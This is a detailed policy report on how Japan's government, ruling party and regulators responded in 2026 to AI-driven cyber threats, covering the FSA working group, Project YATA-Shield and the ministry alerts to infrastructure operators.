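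The ministers agreed only that their experts would exchange more information and identify best practices, as Katayama explained in the FSA's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026). Adnkronos' *G7 Finance Chiefs Worried over Impacts of Middle East Crisis* (2026) reported that specific countermeasures would follow before the summit. In Jiji Press' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026), an interview published two weeks after the Evian summit, Katayama was still saying that the G7 would discuss common criteria for deciding which flaws to fix first. She said no bank could tackle every vulnerability, so each had to identify its critical areas beforehand, such as defences against deposit outflows and money laundering.

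### Who joined on 14 May

The working group first met on 14 May, two days after Bessent's visit. It was meant to give practitioners from finance, IT and government a common understanding of the threat and let them work out responses together. The FSA's *Working Group under the Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures* (2026) lists all the members.

| Group | Members |
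|---|---|
| Financial institutions | MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, Mizuho Bank, Rakuten Bank, Seven Bank, Japan Exchange Group |
| AI developers, cloud companies and IT vendors | Anthropic Japan, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft Japan, Amazon Web Services Japan, IBM Japan, NTT DATA Japan, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Nomura Research Institute, BIPROGY |
| Industry associations and related bodies | Japanese Bankers Association; two associations of regional banks; associations of shinkin banks, credit cooperatives and labour banks, each paired with a central institution of its sector; life insurers; general insurers; securities dealers; Financials ISAC Japan; Center for Financial Industry Information Systems |
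| Government and central bank | FSA (secretariat), Ministry of Finance, Bank of Japan, National Cybersecurity Office, Japan AI Safety Institute |

Reuters, citing the FSA, reported that the group had 36 members (Okasaka, *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*). The FSA's list has 34 entries, but three of them name two bodies each, which makes 37 bodies in total. Leaving out the FSA, which runs the secretariat, gives 36.

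Osamu Terai, the chief information security officer of Mizuho Financial Group, chaired the working group. He had attended the April meeting alongside Mizuho Bank's president, who was then also chairman of the Japanese Bankers Association. The FSA told Reuters that the group would discuss what to do when someone finds a vulnerability, how to defend against attacks, and how to plan for threats that nobody can fully contain. It was also considering sharing information with American and other foreign authorities.

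Technology companies outnumbered the individual financial institutions two to one, reflecting Japanese banks' reliance on vendors. Many banks pay vendors to maintain their systems, as the FSA and the Bank of Japan noted in their letter of 22 May, so a bank president who orders faster patching may depend on engineers at Fujitsu or NTT DATA to do it. Regional banks often share a computer centre as well. The FSA's July report found that sharing saved them money, but that the banks saw a risk of wider breakdowns and of losing the skills to develop and run systems. At some centres, the vendor led the decisions.

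Small institutions were represented only by their associations. Shinkin banks are cooperative banks that serve local people and small firms, and their association joined the group along with the centre that provides their computer services. Financials ISAC Japan, through which financial firms share warnings about attacks, could also pass information on. The FSA told the labour banks that it would share the results with institutions outside the group. No association of payment companies or crypto-asset exchanges appears on the list, although Katayama urged the G7 that same month to do more against North Korea's thefts of crypto-assets. The list also includes no power or telecom companies.

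Anthropic and three of Glasswing's eleven named partners (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services) belonged to the group. They could give Japanese banks information the banks could not get elsewhere, such as what kinds of flaws Mythos was finding and when to expect a surge of patches. They also had products to sell, and by late June Katayama was comparing security tools that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were offering to Japanese financial institutions.

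### Closed proceedings and later sessions

The FSA does not disclose what the group discusses, because the details involve cybersecurity. Minutes showing which bank still ran unsupported software would help an attacker, and banks would speak less freely if they expected publication. But outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic warned members about unpublished flaws in software they use, whether the vendors had enough engineers to patch many banks at once, or how far companies with products to sell shaped the advice. Dates and agendas would reveal much less than minutes, and without them it is hard to tell even how often the group has met.

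Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack* reported that members discussed a draft at a meeting on 20 May. Under the draft, a financial institution might deliberately shut down its systems if an attacker used Mythos to find more flaws than the institution could patch. ThreatCluster's *Japan Considers Financial System Shutdowns Due to AI Cyber Risks* (2026), which summarises an Asahi newspaper article, reports instead that the draft was presented on 14 May.

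The FSA's papers fit the earlier date somewhat better. In its letter of 22 May, the agency called the 14 May session the first, mentioned no second, and presented the group's finished guidance, which keeps the shutdown option. When it described the group's work to asset managers on 10 June, it again mentioned only the 14 May session. The group may still have met again on 20 May, since the FSA did not have to announce a second meeting. If it did not, the members settled the guidance in one session and any drafting they did outside it, which is fast for a group of this size.

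Katayama saw the group's work as continuing after the guidance. On 2 June she said that preparations for testing with Mythos were going ahead under "Japan's version of Glasswing", with vendors taking part. A month later she told Jiji that the FSA was considering using advanced AI models in drills in which financial institutions would practise responding to an attack, and that the financial sector might hold these drills before other industries did. Such drills could begin to show where an attack would do damage, which she had been unable to say in April.

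## 12 to 14 May 2026: the prime minister's order and the ruling party's proposals

The FSA could summon bank presidents but had no authority over hospitals, railways or waterworks. A response covering those sectors required the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. She ordered one on 12 May, the day Bessent finished his talks with Katayama in Tokyo. On 14 May, as the financial working group first met, her Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) gave her proposals broadly in line with her order.

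### Takaichi's order to Matsumoto

Takaichi gave the order at an informal meeting of cabinet members, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*. She told Hisashi Matsumoto, then minister for digital transformation and for cybersecurity, to compile measures as soon as possible. Furukawa was in charge of cybersecurity by late October, when the Prime Minister's Office recorded Takaichi's instructions to him. As an instruction to a minister, the May order placed no duty on any company.

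According to The Star's *Japan to urgently develop cybersecurity measures*, deputy chief cabinet secretary Kei Sato said at a briefing that the order had two parts, the response of critical-infrastructure operators and the finding and removal of vulnerabilities. These roughly match the two delays that help attackers, the wait for a patch and the wait for its installation.

Sato spoke of ensuring cybersecurity "across the entire government", which could mean that every ministry should help or that every ministry should secure its own systems. The Star took the quotation from a Russian news agency, so the exact wording is weak evidence for either reading, but the package that followed did cover government systems. A breach in September had shown that those systems needed better protection. Attackers broke into the Digital Agency's shared office platform through a flaw that the agency knew about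 but had not yet fixed, while its staff were dealing with more urgent ones (梅林, 2026, *松本デジタル相、24.6万件漏えい可能性について説明 「既知の脆弱性を対応前に悪用」*).

Matsumoto told reporters after the cabinet meeting that Japan had to prevent Mythos from being "abused and used to identify vulnerabilities and break into our systems". The Japanese government had little control over who searched for vulnerabilities, because Anthropic decided who could use Mythos and no Japanese ministry could stop a foreign attacker from using another model. The government could do more to prevent break-ins, by getting operators to fix vulnerabilities in their systems.

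The order led to a meeting of ministries and agencies to discuss both parts. According to Sato, Matsumoto would lead work on a package of measures with the ministries and the ruling coalition. *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that the ministries first met on 18 May and adopted the package the same day.

Officials had probably started well before the order, since six days is very little time to agree measures for 15 sectors. A Japanese news report quoted in PulseAugur's *Japan secures access to AI model Mythos for cyber defense* said that the NCO had been preparing the package since just after Anthropic's April announcement, in contact with the US government and AI companies. That account appeared only after the package was out, but a speech on 26 April by Masaaki Taira, who heads the LDP's cybersecurity headquarters, supports it.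 PR Times' *Former Digital Minister Masaaki Taira* (2026) summarised the speech, in which Taira described a wider version of the financial scheme, led by the government's cybersecurity centre and extending to electricity, gas, communications and transport.

So Takaichi seems to have put her authority behind work already under way. Her backing still mattered because the NCO, which coordinates ministries, cannot give them orders. Katayama, who had been running the financial response herself, said on 29 May that she would work closely with Matsumoto and the NCO "following the Prime Minister's instructions", according to the Financial Services Agency.

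### The party's two papers

Taira had previously held both of Matsumoto's posts. When he met Takaichi on 14 May, she told him that finding vulnerabilities was "a race against time" and that she was already giving instructions to draw up and carry out concrete measures. Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* described the document he gave her as a proposal for fundamentally stronger measures on AI, covering all critical-infrastructure operators.

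That proposal was a two-page annex to a longer paper. The six-page main text, *国家安全保障戦略等改定や日本成長戦略策定に向けた提言* (2026), contains the party's recommendations for two things the government was already planning, a new growth strategy and a revision of the National Security Strategy and its two companion documents by the end of the year. The paper was part of the party's normal policy calendar. In April, Taira had told investors and company founders that the LDP settles its policies around the end of that month and combines them into its own growth strategy in late May, and that the government publishes its version two or three weeks later.

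Taira said the annex was a response to news reports in mid-April, when the US government was discussing cyber threats with Anthropic and financial institutions. It deals with what the party calls "highly autonomous AI", with Mythos as the main example. MLex's *Japan moves to address cybersecurity threats from Mythos, frontier AI* (2026) highlighted the annex's description of such systems as "new threats to national cybersecurity".

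To justify hurrying, Taira's headquarters cited a prediction that an open model as good as Mythos might be only a few months away. The annex does not name the forecaster, and Takaichi's order, as reported, did not include this reason. Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's permission, so once such a model was released, Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos would no longer keep attackers from using a model that capable.

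The party wanted the government to start with finance, for much the same reasons Katayama had given in April. It treated the FSA's "Japanese version of Project Glasswing" as a trial, which would be set up with help from the NCO and Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) and then extended to other infrastructure. It wanted the NCO to combine every ministry's measures into one package. The party also called for a project to give Japan, as a country, access to Mythos and later models, including preview versions, early enough to act on what the models found.

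The annex ends with ten tasks and names the bodies responsible for each. The economy ministry and the NCO, for instance, were to press software companies to find and fix flaws early, and the defence ministry was to use AI to strengthen cyber defence. Japan AISI was to evaluate frontier models, write safety guidelines and work with its foreign counterparts.

This last task was ambitious for such a small body. The party had been trying to enlarge Japan AISI since before Mythos, which gave it a much stronger argument for doing so. In December 2025 its AI subcommittee published *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の機能強化に係る緊急提言*, which called for an institute that the world's AI developers would ask to test their models before release. The institute then had about 30 people, and the subcommittee wanted 60, according to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*. Takaichi set a higher target of 200, the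 size of the institute's British counterpart.

The longer paper is mostly about hostile states. Its premise is that there is no longer any useful line between peacetime and wartime in cyberspace, because state-backed groups are said to break into infrastructure in advance so that they can disable it during a conflict. Its main demands on security were:

- The government should carry out the active cyber defence law on schedule, adjust the detailed rules whenever necessary, and use the review due about three years after the law takes full effect in autumn 2027 to consider stronger powers.
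- Ministries should move sensitive information to a highly secure "sovereign cloud" that Japan can run autonomously. The government should decide how to buy and operate it by the end of 2026.
- The NCO should direct action against attackers, such as taking down their servers and publicly naming those responsible, so that attacks keep costing them something.
- The government should strengthen its ability to detect and counter foreign disinformation.

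The part on growth deals more directly with patching. Taira's headquarters wanted local governments, small companies, hospitals and universities to share specialists, know-how and systems, since they struggle to protect themselves alone. It also wanted organisations to deal with old systems that no longer receive patches, and to plan how to keep operating after an attack. These last two measures may help a small hospital more than access to Mythos would, because finding a flaw in an abandoned product does little good if nobody is left to write the patch. The party did not say what any of this would cost. It proposed only that government and business treat the spending as an investment in growth and work out together how to sustain it.

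### Taira's case for involving the American companies

In Jiji Press' *Japan’s Mythos Response “Must Involve Big Tech”* (2026), an interview published on 19 May, Taira said the response had to involve the large US technology companies. A senior Anthropic official had just told him that the company would cooperate in any way it could. But he thought the prime minister's office would also have to work with the White House, because the risks now extended to diplomacy and security, which companies could not judge.

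He expected AI developers to stop releasing their strongest models to everyone and offer them only to trusted partners. Countries without access would have weaker defences than those with it, so Japan had to make sure it was included and join with like-minded countries to negotiate from a stronger position. He thought Japan had a good chance of being included. The LDP had been building relationships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for three and a half years, and Japan had set out to be the world's most "AI-friendly" country, in contrast to the European Union, which had extensive regulation.

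A more practical argument also supports his conclusion. Japan depends on Microsoft to write patches for Windows, so a response that left out the American companies could speed up installation but would do little to shorten the wait for the patch itself.

One objection is that this makes Japan more dependent on a few foreign companies and on the government that oversees them. *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* (鶴岡, 2025), a set of slides from Japan's economy ministry, had already warned that relying entirely on foreign AI could widen the country's "digital deficit", the gap between what it pays for foreign digital services and what it earns from its own. The deficit was already ¥6.7 trillion in 2024.

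The greater security danger is that someone else can delay or withdraw the access. On 29 May, while the promised access to Mythos was still outstanding, Katayama said that when the Americans say two weeks, "it sometimes turns into four weeks". She thought Washington might still be considering how to handle an executive order, and she raised the question of Anthropic's relationship with the US Department of War. Japan could not settle either matter. She said OpenAI did not have the same constraints and was going ahead with access for some Japanese banks, but that it too was coordinating with the US government.

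Taira's partial answer was that some earlier models could also find vulnerabilities, so Japan could act without Mythos. Anthropic's tests support this, since Mythos's clearest advantage over its predecessor was in writing exploits. Defenders need exploits less often, though a working one helps them decide which flaw to fix first. A bank that lost access to Mythos would be worse off, but it could still use earlier models to find vulnerabilities.

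His party also wanted more independence. The longer paper called for research and a stronger domestic industry to make Japan autonomous in cybersecurity. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), dated the same day as the interview, advocated a shift from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty", which suggests that the party cared more about keeping control of AI than about building every model in Japan. These aims fit Taira's argument if the American companies help now and Japanese ones take over some of the work later. But the longer paper set no date or budget for building up the domestic industry, whereas the party wanted access to the American models as soon as possible.

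On balance, Taira was right about May 2026. Japanese operators already depended on American companies for patches, and refusing to work with those companies would not have changed that. The new risk would come later, if banks and ministries built their routine checks around a model that a foreign company or government could switch off. Using several suppliers would reduce that risk, but if all of them were American, the US government could still cut off Japan's access.

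### The party's demands and the package of 18 May

The health ministry's summary, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, lists the nine measures in the government's package, Project YATA-Shield, under the same two headings as the party's ten tasks. Sato had already used those headings on 12 May, two days before Taira delivered his proposal, so the government did not necessarily copy them from the party. Sato had also warned of a dramatic increase in the speed and scale of attacks, a phrase that recurs in both the party's annex and the NCO's alert of 18 May. Officials and party members were probably working from shared drafts, and it is unclear who first suggested what.

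The party's demands compare with the package as follows:

- Closer work with foreign governments and large technology companies: included.
- Pressure on software companies to find and fix flaws early: included, as an alert to vendors.
- Technical support from Japan AISI: included.
- Development of new technology: included.
- Use of AI to strengthen cyber defence: included.
- Warnings to critical-infrastructure operators: included, as the alert of 18 May.
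- Extension of the financial scheme to other sectors: included.
- Help with training specialists: included.
- Protection of the government's own systems: included.
- Protection of local governments' systems: no separate measure in the summary, although the alert applied to local governments too.
- National access to Mythos and later models: no separate measure in the summary. Access to Mythos followed in June.
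- The longer paper's sovereign cloud and stronger action against attackers: not among the nine measures. The party had addressed these to the security strategy due at the end of the year.

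## 18 May 2026: Project YATA-Shield, the package for 15 sectors

The National Cybersecurity Office (NCO) presented the reasoning behind Project YATA-Shield and its nine measures on a single slide, with one line per measure. The health ministry reproduced the slide. Most of the practical content is in three alerts that the government issued with the package, one each for critical-infrastructure operators, government bodies and software vendors.

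According to Jiji Press, the NCO, the National Police Agency, the FSA, the Digital Agency and the defence ministry sent senior officials to the meeting that adopted the package. Jiji's list omits the health, economy and transport ministries, which together oversee 12 of the 15 sectors, but all three signed the alert for operators.

### The mirror and the premise

YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI". It also alludes to Yata no Kagami, the sacred mirror among Japan's imperial treasures. The NCO said that the mirror shows things accurately, and that the government likewise wanted to recognise the threat from AI correctly and then defend against it. This was an ambitious aim in May because Japanese officials could not yet try Mythos themselves.

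The package starts from the idea that the same AI can help software companies find and fix flaws sooner and help operators notice intrusions, but can also let attackers strike faster and at more targets. The NCO and its eight co-signatories therefore told operators to assume that attackers would misuse such models, and to use the models for defence as well.

Operators have to patch faster whether AI gives the advantage to software companies, which would then issue more patches, or to attackers, who would make each unpatched flaw more dangerous. The central request to operators therefore did not depend on whether Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do. But a hurried patch can itself stop a service, so operators still need to know roughly how large the threat is to judge whether to take that risk.

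The NCO noted on its slide that Anthropic was limiting Mythos to large technology companies, infrastructure operators and similar users, and that OpenAI was giving GPT-5.5-Cyber only to some verified users. The NCO also drew on warnings from the British and American governments. The lawyers Shimizu and Ishikawa say the package treats the misuse of frontier AI as an unprecedented threat. The operators' alert is calmer and deals mostly with ordinary security work.

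### Five measures on finding and fixing vulnerabilities

One measure is to **work with foreign governments and large technology firms**. Japan needs both because foreign companies write much of the software its operators run and develop the models that find flaws in it. Jiji's account of the package also includes AI developers as partners. The slide's line on this measure does not specify which governments or companies would take part, or whether the work would include access to Mythos. The measure also depends on the partners' willingness, since a Japanese ministry can only ask for their help.

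The government issued an alert asking software vendors to use AI to find flaws early and to get patches to customers sooner. Of the measures in the package, this one most directly addresses the wait for a patch.

**Technical support from Japan AISI.** The NCO described the role of Japan's AI Safety Institute only as "technical support, etc.", without saying whom the institute would support or how. The phrase appears under finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so it most likely means that the institute would advise others on what the models can do and how to use them to search for flaws.

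Later decisions fit that reading. On 26 October Takaichi told ministers to bring forward AI-based checks of their own systems for vulnerabilities and to draw on Japan AISI's knowledge, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The ministers remained responsible for the checks. The government's annual cybersecurity plan, adopted on 31 July, also called for drastically strengthening the institute, Shimizu and Ishikawa report.

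**Technology development.** The slide lists no project, but the state was already funding research of this kind. A Cabinet Office programme covers AI that searches for vulnerabilities, AI tools for testing the defences of industrial control systems, and a platform for sharing security information that would run on Japanese generative models. It is unclear whether YATA-Shield added anything to this work.

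In its 2026 white paper, the Internal Affairs and Communications Ministry makes the case for developing such tools in Japan. Japanese organisations mostly use foreign security products. Foreign makers collect data on attacks worldwide and use it to improve their products, while Japanese makers, with a small share of the market, see too few attacks to do the same. The ministry worries that foreign suppliers may give low priority to attacks specific to Japan, or may stop supplying a product that has no substitute.

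One remedy is CYNEX, a scheme run by the state research institute NICT to share threat data and support Japanese products. It had 107 member organisations by the end of March 2026. The scheme is sensible but slow, since new Japanese products may reduce the dependence only after some years, and the NCO was warning about a flood of patches that might arrive within months.

**AI for cyber response.** This part of the slide also does not specify whose abilities the government meant to improve. The alert to operators says AI could, for example, help them detect threats, handle incidents and find vulnerabilities. A footnote warns them to guard against leaks and against an AI company using their data for training. The warning matters most when an operator uses AI to look for flaws in its own programs, because it may have to give the model code that would be useful to an attacker.

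### Four measures on operators and government bodies

The slide adds "etc." after the alerts to operators, which allows for other steps. Jiji reported that the government would also gather and analyse security information for operators.

The FSA's working group, which had first met four days earlier, brought banks together with the companies that write and maintain their software. The NCO wanted something similar in other sectors, but did not specify on its slide which sectors would come next or by when.

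A similar group would be harder to organise in other sectors. A few large banks and vendors could represent much of Japanese finance. Hospitals are far more numerous and have no equivalent of the three megabanks, and the authorities that run waterworks must also pay for roads and schools. Including vendors may be the useful part to copy, since a vendor that changes how it delivers patches can help all its customers at once.

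**Training.** The operators' alert recommends two existing courses: a programme at the state-run Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) for core security staff, and NICT's CYDER exercise. In CYDER, teams use real machines in a copy of an organisation's network to practise detecting, responding to and reporting an attack, then restoring the systems. The Internal Affairs and Communications Ministry counted 3,989 participants in the 2025 financial year and more than 29,000 since 2017.

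National bodies, local governments and infrastructure operators have to share those places, and Japan has more than 1,700 municipalities. Of the 106 classroom sessions in 2025, 78 were at beginner level and only five were for security specialists. The ministry also tried out an online version of the practical course for local governments, which should help small towns that cannot spare someone to travel. CYDER prepares people for the hours after an intrusion, but it less clearly prepares them for the other problem in the alert, deciding which of many patches to install first.

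**Government systems.** The government also applied the package to itself, mainly through the alert to government bodies. NICT was already collecting and analysing data from its own sensors on government computers, a project that moved from trials to full operation in December 2025.

### Three alerts compared

The NCO set the three alerts side by side on a second slide, which the transport ministry also reproduced.

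| | Operators | Government bodies | Software vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should lead | Top management | Head of the organisation | Not specified |
| Basic security | Basic controls, isolation and recovery, with reference to the unified standard for critical infrastructure | The same, with reference to the government's own standard | Reduce vulnerabilities before releasing software |
| Vulnerabilities | Assess the risk, then patch or limit the danger promptly | Review how patches are managed and installed, then patch or limit the danger promptly | Find flaws in released software, write patches early and deliver them early |
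| Checks | Government checks on progress | Checks by each body and audits by the NCO | None listed |

Ministries had to review their patching procedures, a more specific instruction than companies received. They also faced stricter oversight, because the NCO audits government systems but has no such authority over companies such as railways.

The slide lists no standard for vendors to meet and no one to check on them, although operators and ministries can install only the patches that vendors write. The Japanese government has little power over a software company in California. Most vendors have commercial reasons to fix serious flaws, but those reasons are weaker for an old product that brings in no new sales. Vendors that deliver patches earlier may also test them less, which leaves more of the testing to customers.

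*Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats* (Sakamaki, 2026) reported that the government had urged all three groups to strengthen their defences with advanced AI tools. This describes the request to vendors well but overemphasises AI in the request to operators, because the alert lists AI tools among the extra steps to consider once the basics are in place.

### What the government asked of operators

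According to a footnote in the NCO's text, the operators' alert covers the 15 sectors as well as defence companies and the infrastructure companies that the government has designated under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022. Shimizu and Ishikawa point out that some of those designated companies had been outside the critical-infrastructure plan.

#### Leadership by top management

The alert begins with management, describing security as an investment a company needs for its future business. It asks executives to set a risk policy, provide money and staff, check what their people have done and deal with the problems they find.

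A security team usually cannot decide by itself to take a payment system or a signalling computer out of service for an urgent patch. Someone with authority over both the business and its computers has to weigh the certain disruption of a shutdown against a possible later attack.

#### Basic controls

The NCO and its co-signatories then list nine basic controls. The transport ministry gave examples of each in a plainer version of 28 May:

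- Asset management: keep an inventory, draw up network diagrams and watch for unapproved devices.
- Risk assessment: work out what could happen to each asset and which risks to deal with first.
- Vulnerability management: test regularly for flaws, patch quickly and replace equipment where necessary.
- Accounts and access: give as few people as possible as few rights as possible, and require more than a password.
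- Monitoring: analyse logs and keep a constant watch for misuse and faults.
- Backups: store copies separately and practise restoring them.
- Continuity planning: prepare for cyberattacks as well as natural disasters, and decide what to restore first.
- Incident response: settle procedures in advance, including how to inform management and how to cut connections or stop a system.
- Supply chain: find out how well contractors protect themselves, and control them through contracts and audits.

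These measures are not new, but Sakamoto, the Daiwa data scientist, wrote three days after the alert that no decisive countermeasure to Mythos existed yet, so the government had no better list to offer. The attacks Britain saw in the autumn support the government's choice, but the Zero Energy test showed that careful configuration may not be enough when nobody is watching. Monitoring, backups and rehearsed recovery may therefore deserve more of an operator's budget than their place on the list suggests.

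The transport ministry also warned operators that a closed network, one not connected to the internet, is not necessarily safe. An attack can still enter through an engineer's laptop or a supplier's maintenance line. Many operators of physical equipment have relied on this separation, so this may be the most useful sentence in the ministry's slides for them.

#### Isolation and recovery

For isolation and recovery, the alert cites *CI Fortify*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Isolation means that an operator deliberately cuts its connections to outside networks and keeps providing its service with limited communications. Recovery means that the operator, while still isolated, can quickly restore an important system that attackers have damaged. Both require written plans and practice.

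How well isolation works depends on the service. A waterworks may be able to run its pumps for days with on-site staff and no outside connection. A bank that cuts itself off can protect its records but can no longer send payments, which is much of what its customers need. Isolation also blocks automatic updates and remote engineers, which help with repair, so an operator has to arrange beforehand how patches and people will reach the system.

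#### Zero trust and threat hunting

The alert also recommends zero trust and threat hunting to operators that want to go beyond the basics. A zero-trust system keeps verifying every request, even from users and devices already inside the company's network. In threat hunting, staff assume that someone has already broken in and search for odd behaviour and traces of an attack without waiting for an alarm.

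Zero trust and threat hunting both help against an attacker who is already inside a network and uses AI to move from machine to machine. Zero trust checks each move, and threat hunting gives defenders a chance to notice the moves. But a large organisation cannot rebuild its network around zero trust in a few months, and threat hunting needs experienced people, whom Japan lacks. It was reasonable to recommend these steps without expecting every small operator to take them.

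#### Ranking many vulnerabilities at once

Under the last part of the alert, which covers patches, operators should review known flaws they have not fixed, collect information on new ones, and assess each risk quickly. They can then install the patch or limit the danger another way. When many flaws need attention at once, operators should rank them by the impact of the flaw, the risk of misuse and the effect on the business.

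A waterworks might learn of three flaws on the same morning. The first is in the gateway staff use to log in from home, and an exploit is already circulating, so the waterworks would patch it that day. The second is in the controllers that run the pumps, which outsiders can hardly reach and engineers can patch only by stopping the pumps. The waterworks would block all unnecessary connections to them until the next maintenance stop. The third is in the billing program and does little harm, so it would be left for later.

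The ranking is easy here because the facts are clear. In practice, the risk of misuse is the hardest thing to judge, and AI makes past experience a poor guide to it. An operator may have left a flaw unfixed for years because only an expert could exploit it, and Mythos made that reason much weaker. Operators therefore have good reason to review old, unfixed flaws, and doing so may be the most demanding request in the alert.

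The alert gives no weights for the three criteria, so two competent operators could rank the same flaws differently. Ranking also leaves some known flaws open for a while, and attackers got into the Digital Agency's platform in September through such a flaw. The NCO suggests that operators decide the procedure in advance and share information with their industry association and ministry, which makes such mistakes less likely but cannot rule them out.

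### How one operator's report reaches the others

The alert also asks operators to contact the NCO, through their ministry or a similar channel, whenever they confirm an incident or signs of one. This request is broader than the one in the older action plan, which largely let operators decide whether a report was appropriate.

Suppose a gas company sees an administrator's account log in at three in the morning from an unfamiliar address and start copying files. Nothing has broken and customers still have gas. The company blocks the account and reports the address, the time, the account's behaviour and the remote-access product involved to the economy ministry, which oversees its sector. The ministry passes this to the NCO. The company also consults the prefectural police, as requested in the alert, because an attack on gas equipment might require a response on site as well as online.

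The NCO compares reports across sectors. A hospital may have reported the same address to the health ministry two days earlier, and neither ministry would necessarily have known of the other's case. From the two reports, the NCO can conclude that someone is attacking users of that product one after another. It removes the details that identify the gas company and the hospital and sends a warning to the ministries. They pass it to each sector's information-sharing body, which sends it to individual companies. A railway that uses the same product can then search its own logs for the address, perhaps before the intruder has done any damage there.

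The scheme works only if the gas company reports something that has not yet hurt it. The company benefits when others report, but it gains little from its own report and may fear questions from its ministry. Removing names helps, but in a sector with only a few large companies, competitors may still guess which one reported.

Another weakness is the number of organisations that handle the information. The gas company's report goes through the ministry, and the warning then goes through a ministry and a sector body before reaching the railway, so at least three organisations sit between the two companies. In the alert, the government asked for fast patching but set no time limit for reports. By November, Takaichi wanted much faster reporting. According to the Prime Minister's Office, she told ministers to aim to notify the NCO of an attack on key infrastructure within a few hours if possible,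 and on the same day at the latest. Her reason was the speed of AI-era attacks, which was also the premise of the May package.

### Requests without penalties

Neither the NCO's slides nor the operators' alert mentions a budget, a deadline or a penalty. For timing, they use words such as "promptly" and "early". Operators were to fund the work themselves, which is probably why the alert stresses that security is an investment. That is easier for a large electricity company to accept than for a town whose council has already set the year's budget. By contrast, the cabinet released about ¥10 billion from its reserve funds for urgent needs on 6 November, while preparing a separate emergency package.

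In the alert, the government also urges some measures more strongly than others. It "requests" leadership by management, the basic controls, prompt patching and incident reports. It "recommends" zero trust, threat hunting and the use of AI, and asks operators to "consider" the training courses. A company that did only the basics would therefore meet most of the requests.

The requests carried some weight because the government said it would check, through ministries and other bodies, whether operators had carried out the basic controls. It said it would do this flexibly and as needed, and asked operators to cooperate. A bank or an airline has good reason to take its supervisor's questions seriously even when there is no threat of a fine. But the alert does not say how often ministries would ask, what evidence they would accept or what would happen to an operator that had done nothing.

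The ministries also had little to check against. Shimizu and Ishikawa explain that Japan had no common measure of security across the sectors until the unified standard of 31 July, and that levels varied between operators. The government had not listed the operators by name either. In May the standard was still a draft, so the alert could do little more than refer to it.

In some sectors, a ministry could connect the alert to an existing law. On 25 May the transport ministry sent a notice about the alert to prefectural governors, the water utilities it licenses and the bulk suppliers that sell water to utilities. A further notice from the ministry (国土交通省, 2026) dealt with private water systems, such as those that serve a company's housing. It asked prefectures, cities and Tokyo's wards to remind the owners of these systems to meet the technical standards on cybersecurity under the Waterworks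 Act. The alert created no new duty for the owners, who already had to meet those standards.

The alert's text also spread beyond the 15 sectors, to car-making. On 27 July two associations of Japanese car and car-parts makers sent their suppliers a request that repeats much of the alert's opening almost word for word, including the appeal for leadership by management. A parts maker that might ignore a government notice is likely to read one from the industry that buys its products. However, the request went out ten weeks after the alert, a long delay given that the alert warned about speed.

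The package's progress is difficult to measure. On 31 July ministers reported on it to the Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters, which made the package one of two priorities for the year. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi then told the ministers to further strengthen operators' handling of vulnerabilities. The office's account does not include the number of operators that had reviewed their old flaws, rehearsed isolation or answered a ministry's questions.

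## 21 May 2026 onward: local governments, telecom companies, broadcasters and transport operators

After the 18 May alert, each ministry had to get the operators it oversees to respond. The Internal Affairs and Communications Ministry oversaw the most varied group: telecom companies, broadcasters, the post office and every local government in Japan. On 21 May its minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, made the same requests to all of them at one meeting.

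### The meeting of 21 May

Eleven bodies attended, according to a footnote in the ministry's 2026 white paper.

| Field | Bodies at the meeting |
|---|---|
| Telecoms | Telecommunications Carriers Association; ICT-ISAC, through which telecom companies share warnings about attacks |
| Broadcasting | NHK, the public broadcaster; Japan Commercial Broadcasters Association; Japan Cable and Telecommunications Association |
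| Local government | National associations of governors, of city mayors, and of towns and villages; J-LIS, the agency for local governments' information systems |
| Post | Japan Post |
| Research | NICT, the state institute that runs the CYDER exercises |

Japan Post was there ten weeks before the government added postal services to its list of critical infrastructure.

Hayashi asked the eleven to have their top managers plan a risk-based response, including vulnerability checks and prompt patching, and to set aside money and staff for it. He also called for more effort to prevent service disruptions and information leaks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures*. The ministry reaffirmed plans to work more closely with local governments and companies. All of this closely follows the alert, and the main difference was that a minister made the requests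 in person.

Neither account includes any reply from the eleven bodies. The carriers' views are known from later hearings, but not those of the mayors, who had the most obvious reason to object that they lacked the money.

Most of Hayashi's guests represented associations, which also limited what the meeting could achieve. An association of towns can forward a request to its members but cannot hire an engineer for them. By contrast, the presidents of Japan's three largest banks, whom Katayama had met in April, could order their own staff to start work.

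### Why one request means different work

A telecom company has to protect its own systems, as a bank does, but it also carries other people's traffic, including attacks on banks and hospitals. It may notice an attack before the victim does, although the law limits how closely it may inspect the traffic.

The worst time for a broadcaster to go off the air is during an earthquake or typhoon, when people use radio and television to find out whether to evacuate. An attacker who took a station off the air then would do more harm than one who stole its files. Spare equipment and practice in working without the usual computers may therefore matter more to a broadcaster than patching as fast as possible. A station that transmits around the clock also has few quiet hours to install patches.

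Residents must give their local governments data such as addresses, family details, tax records and benefit claims, and they cannot switch to another municipality without moving. Few municipalities have specialists to protect this data.

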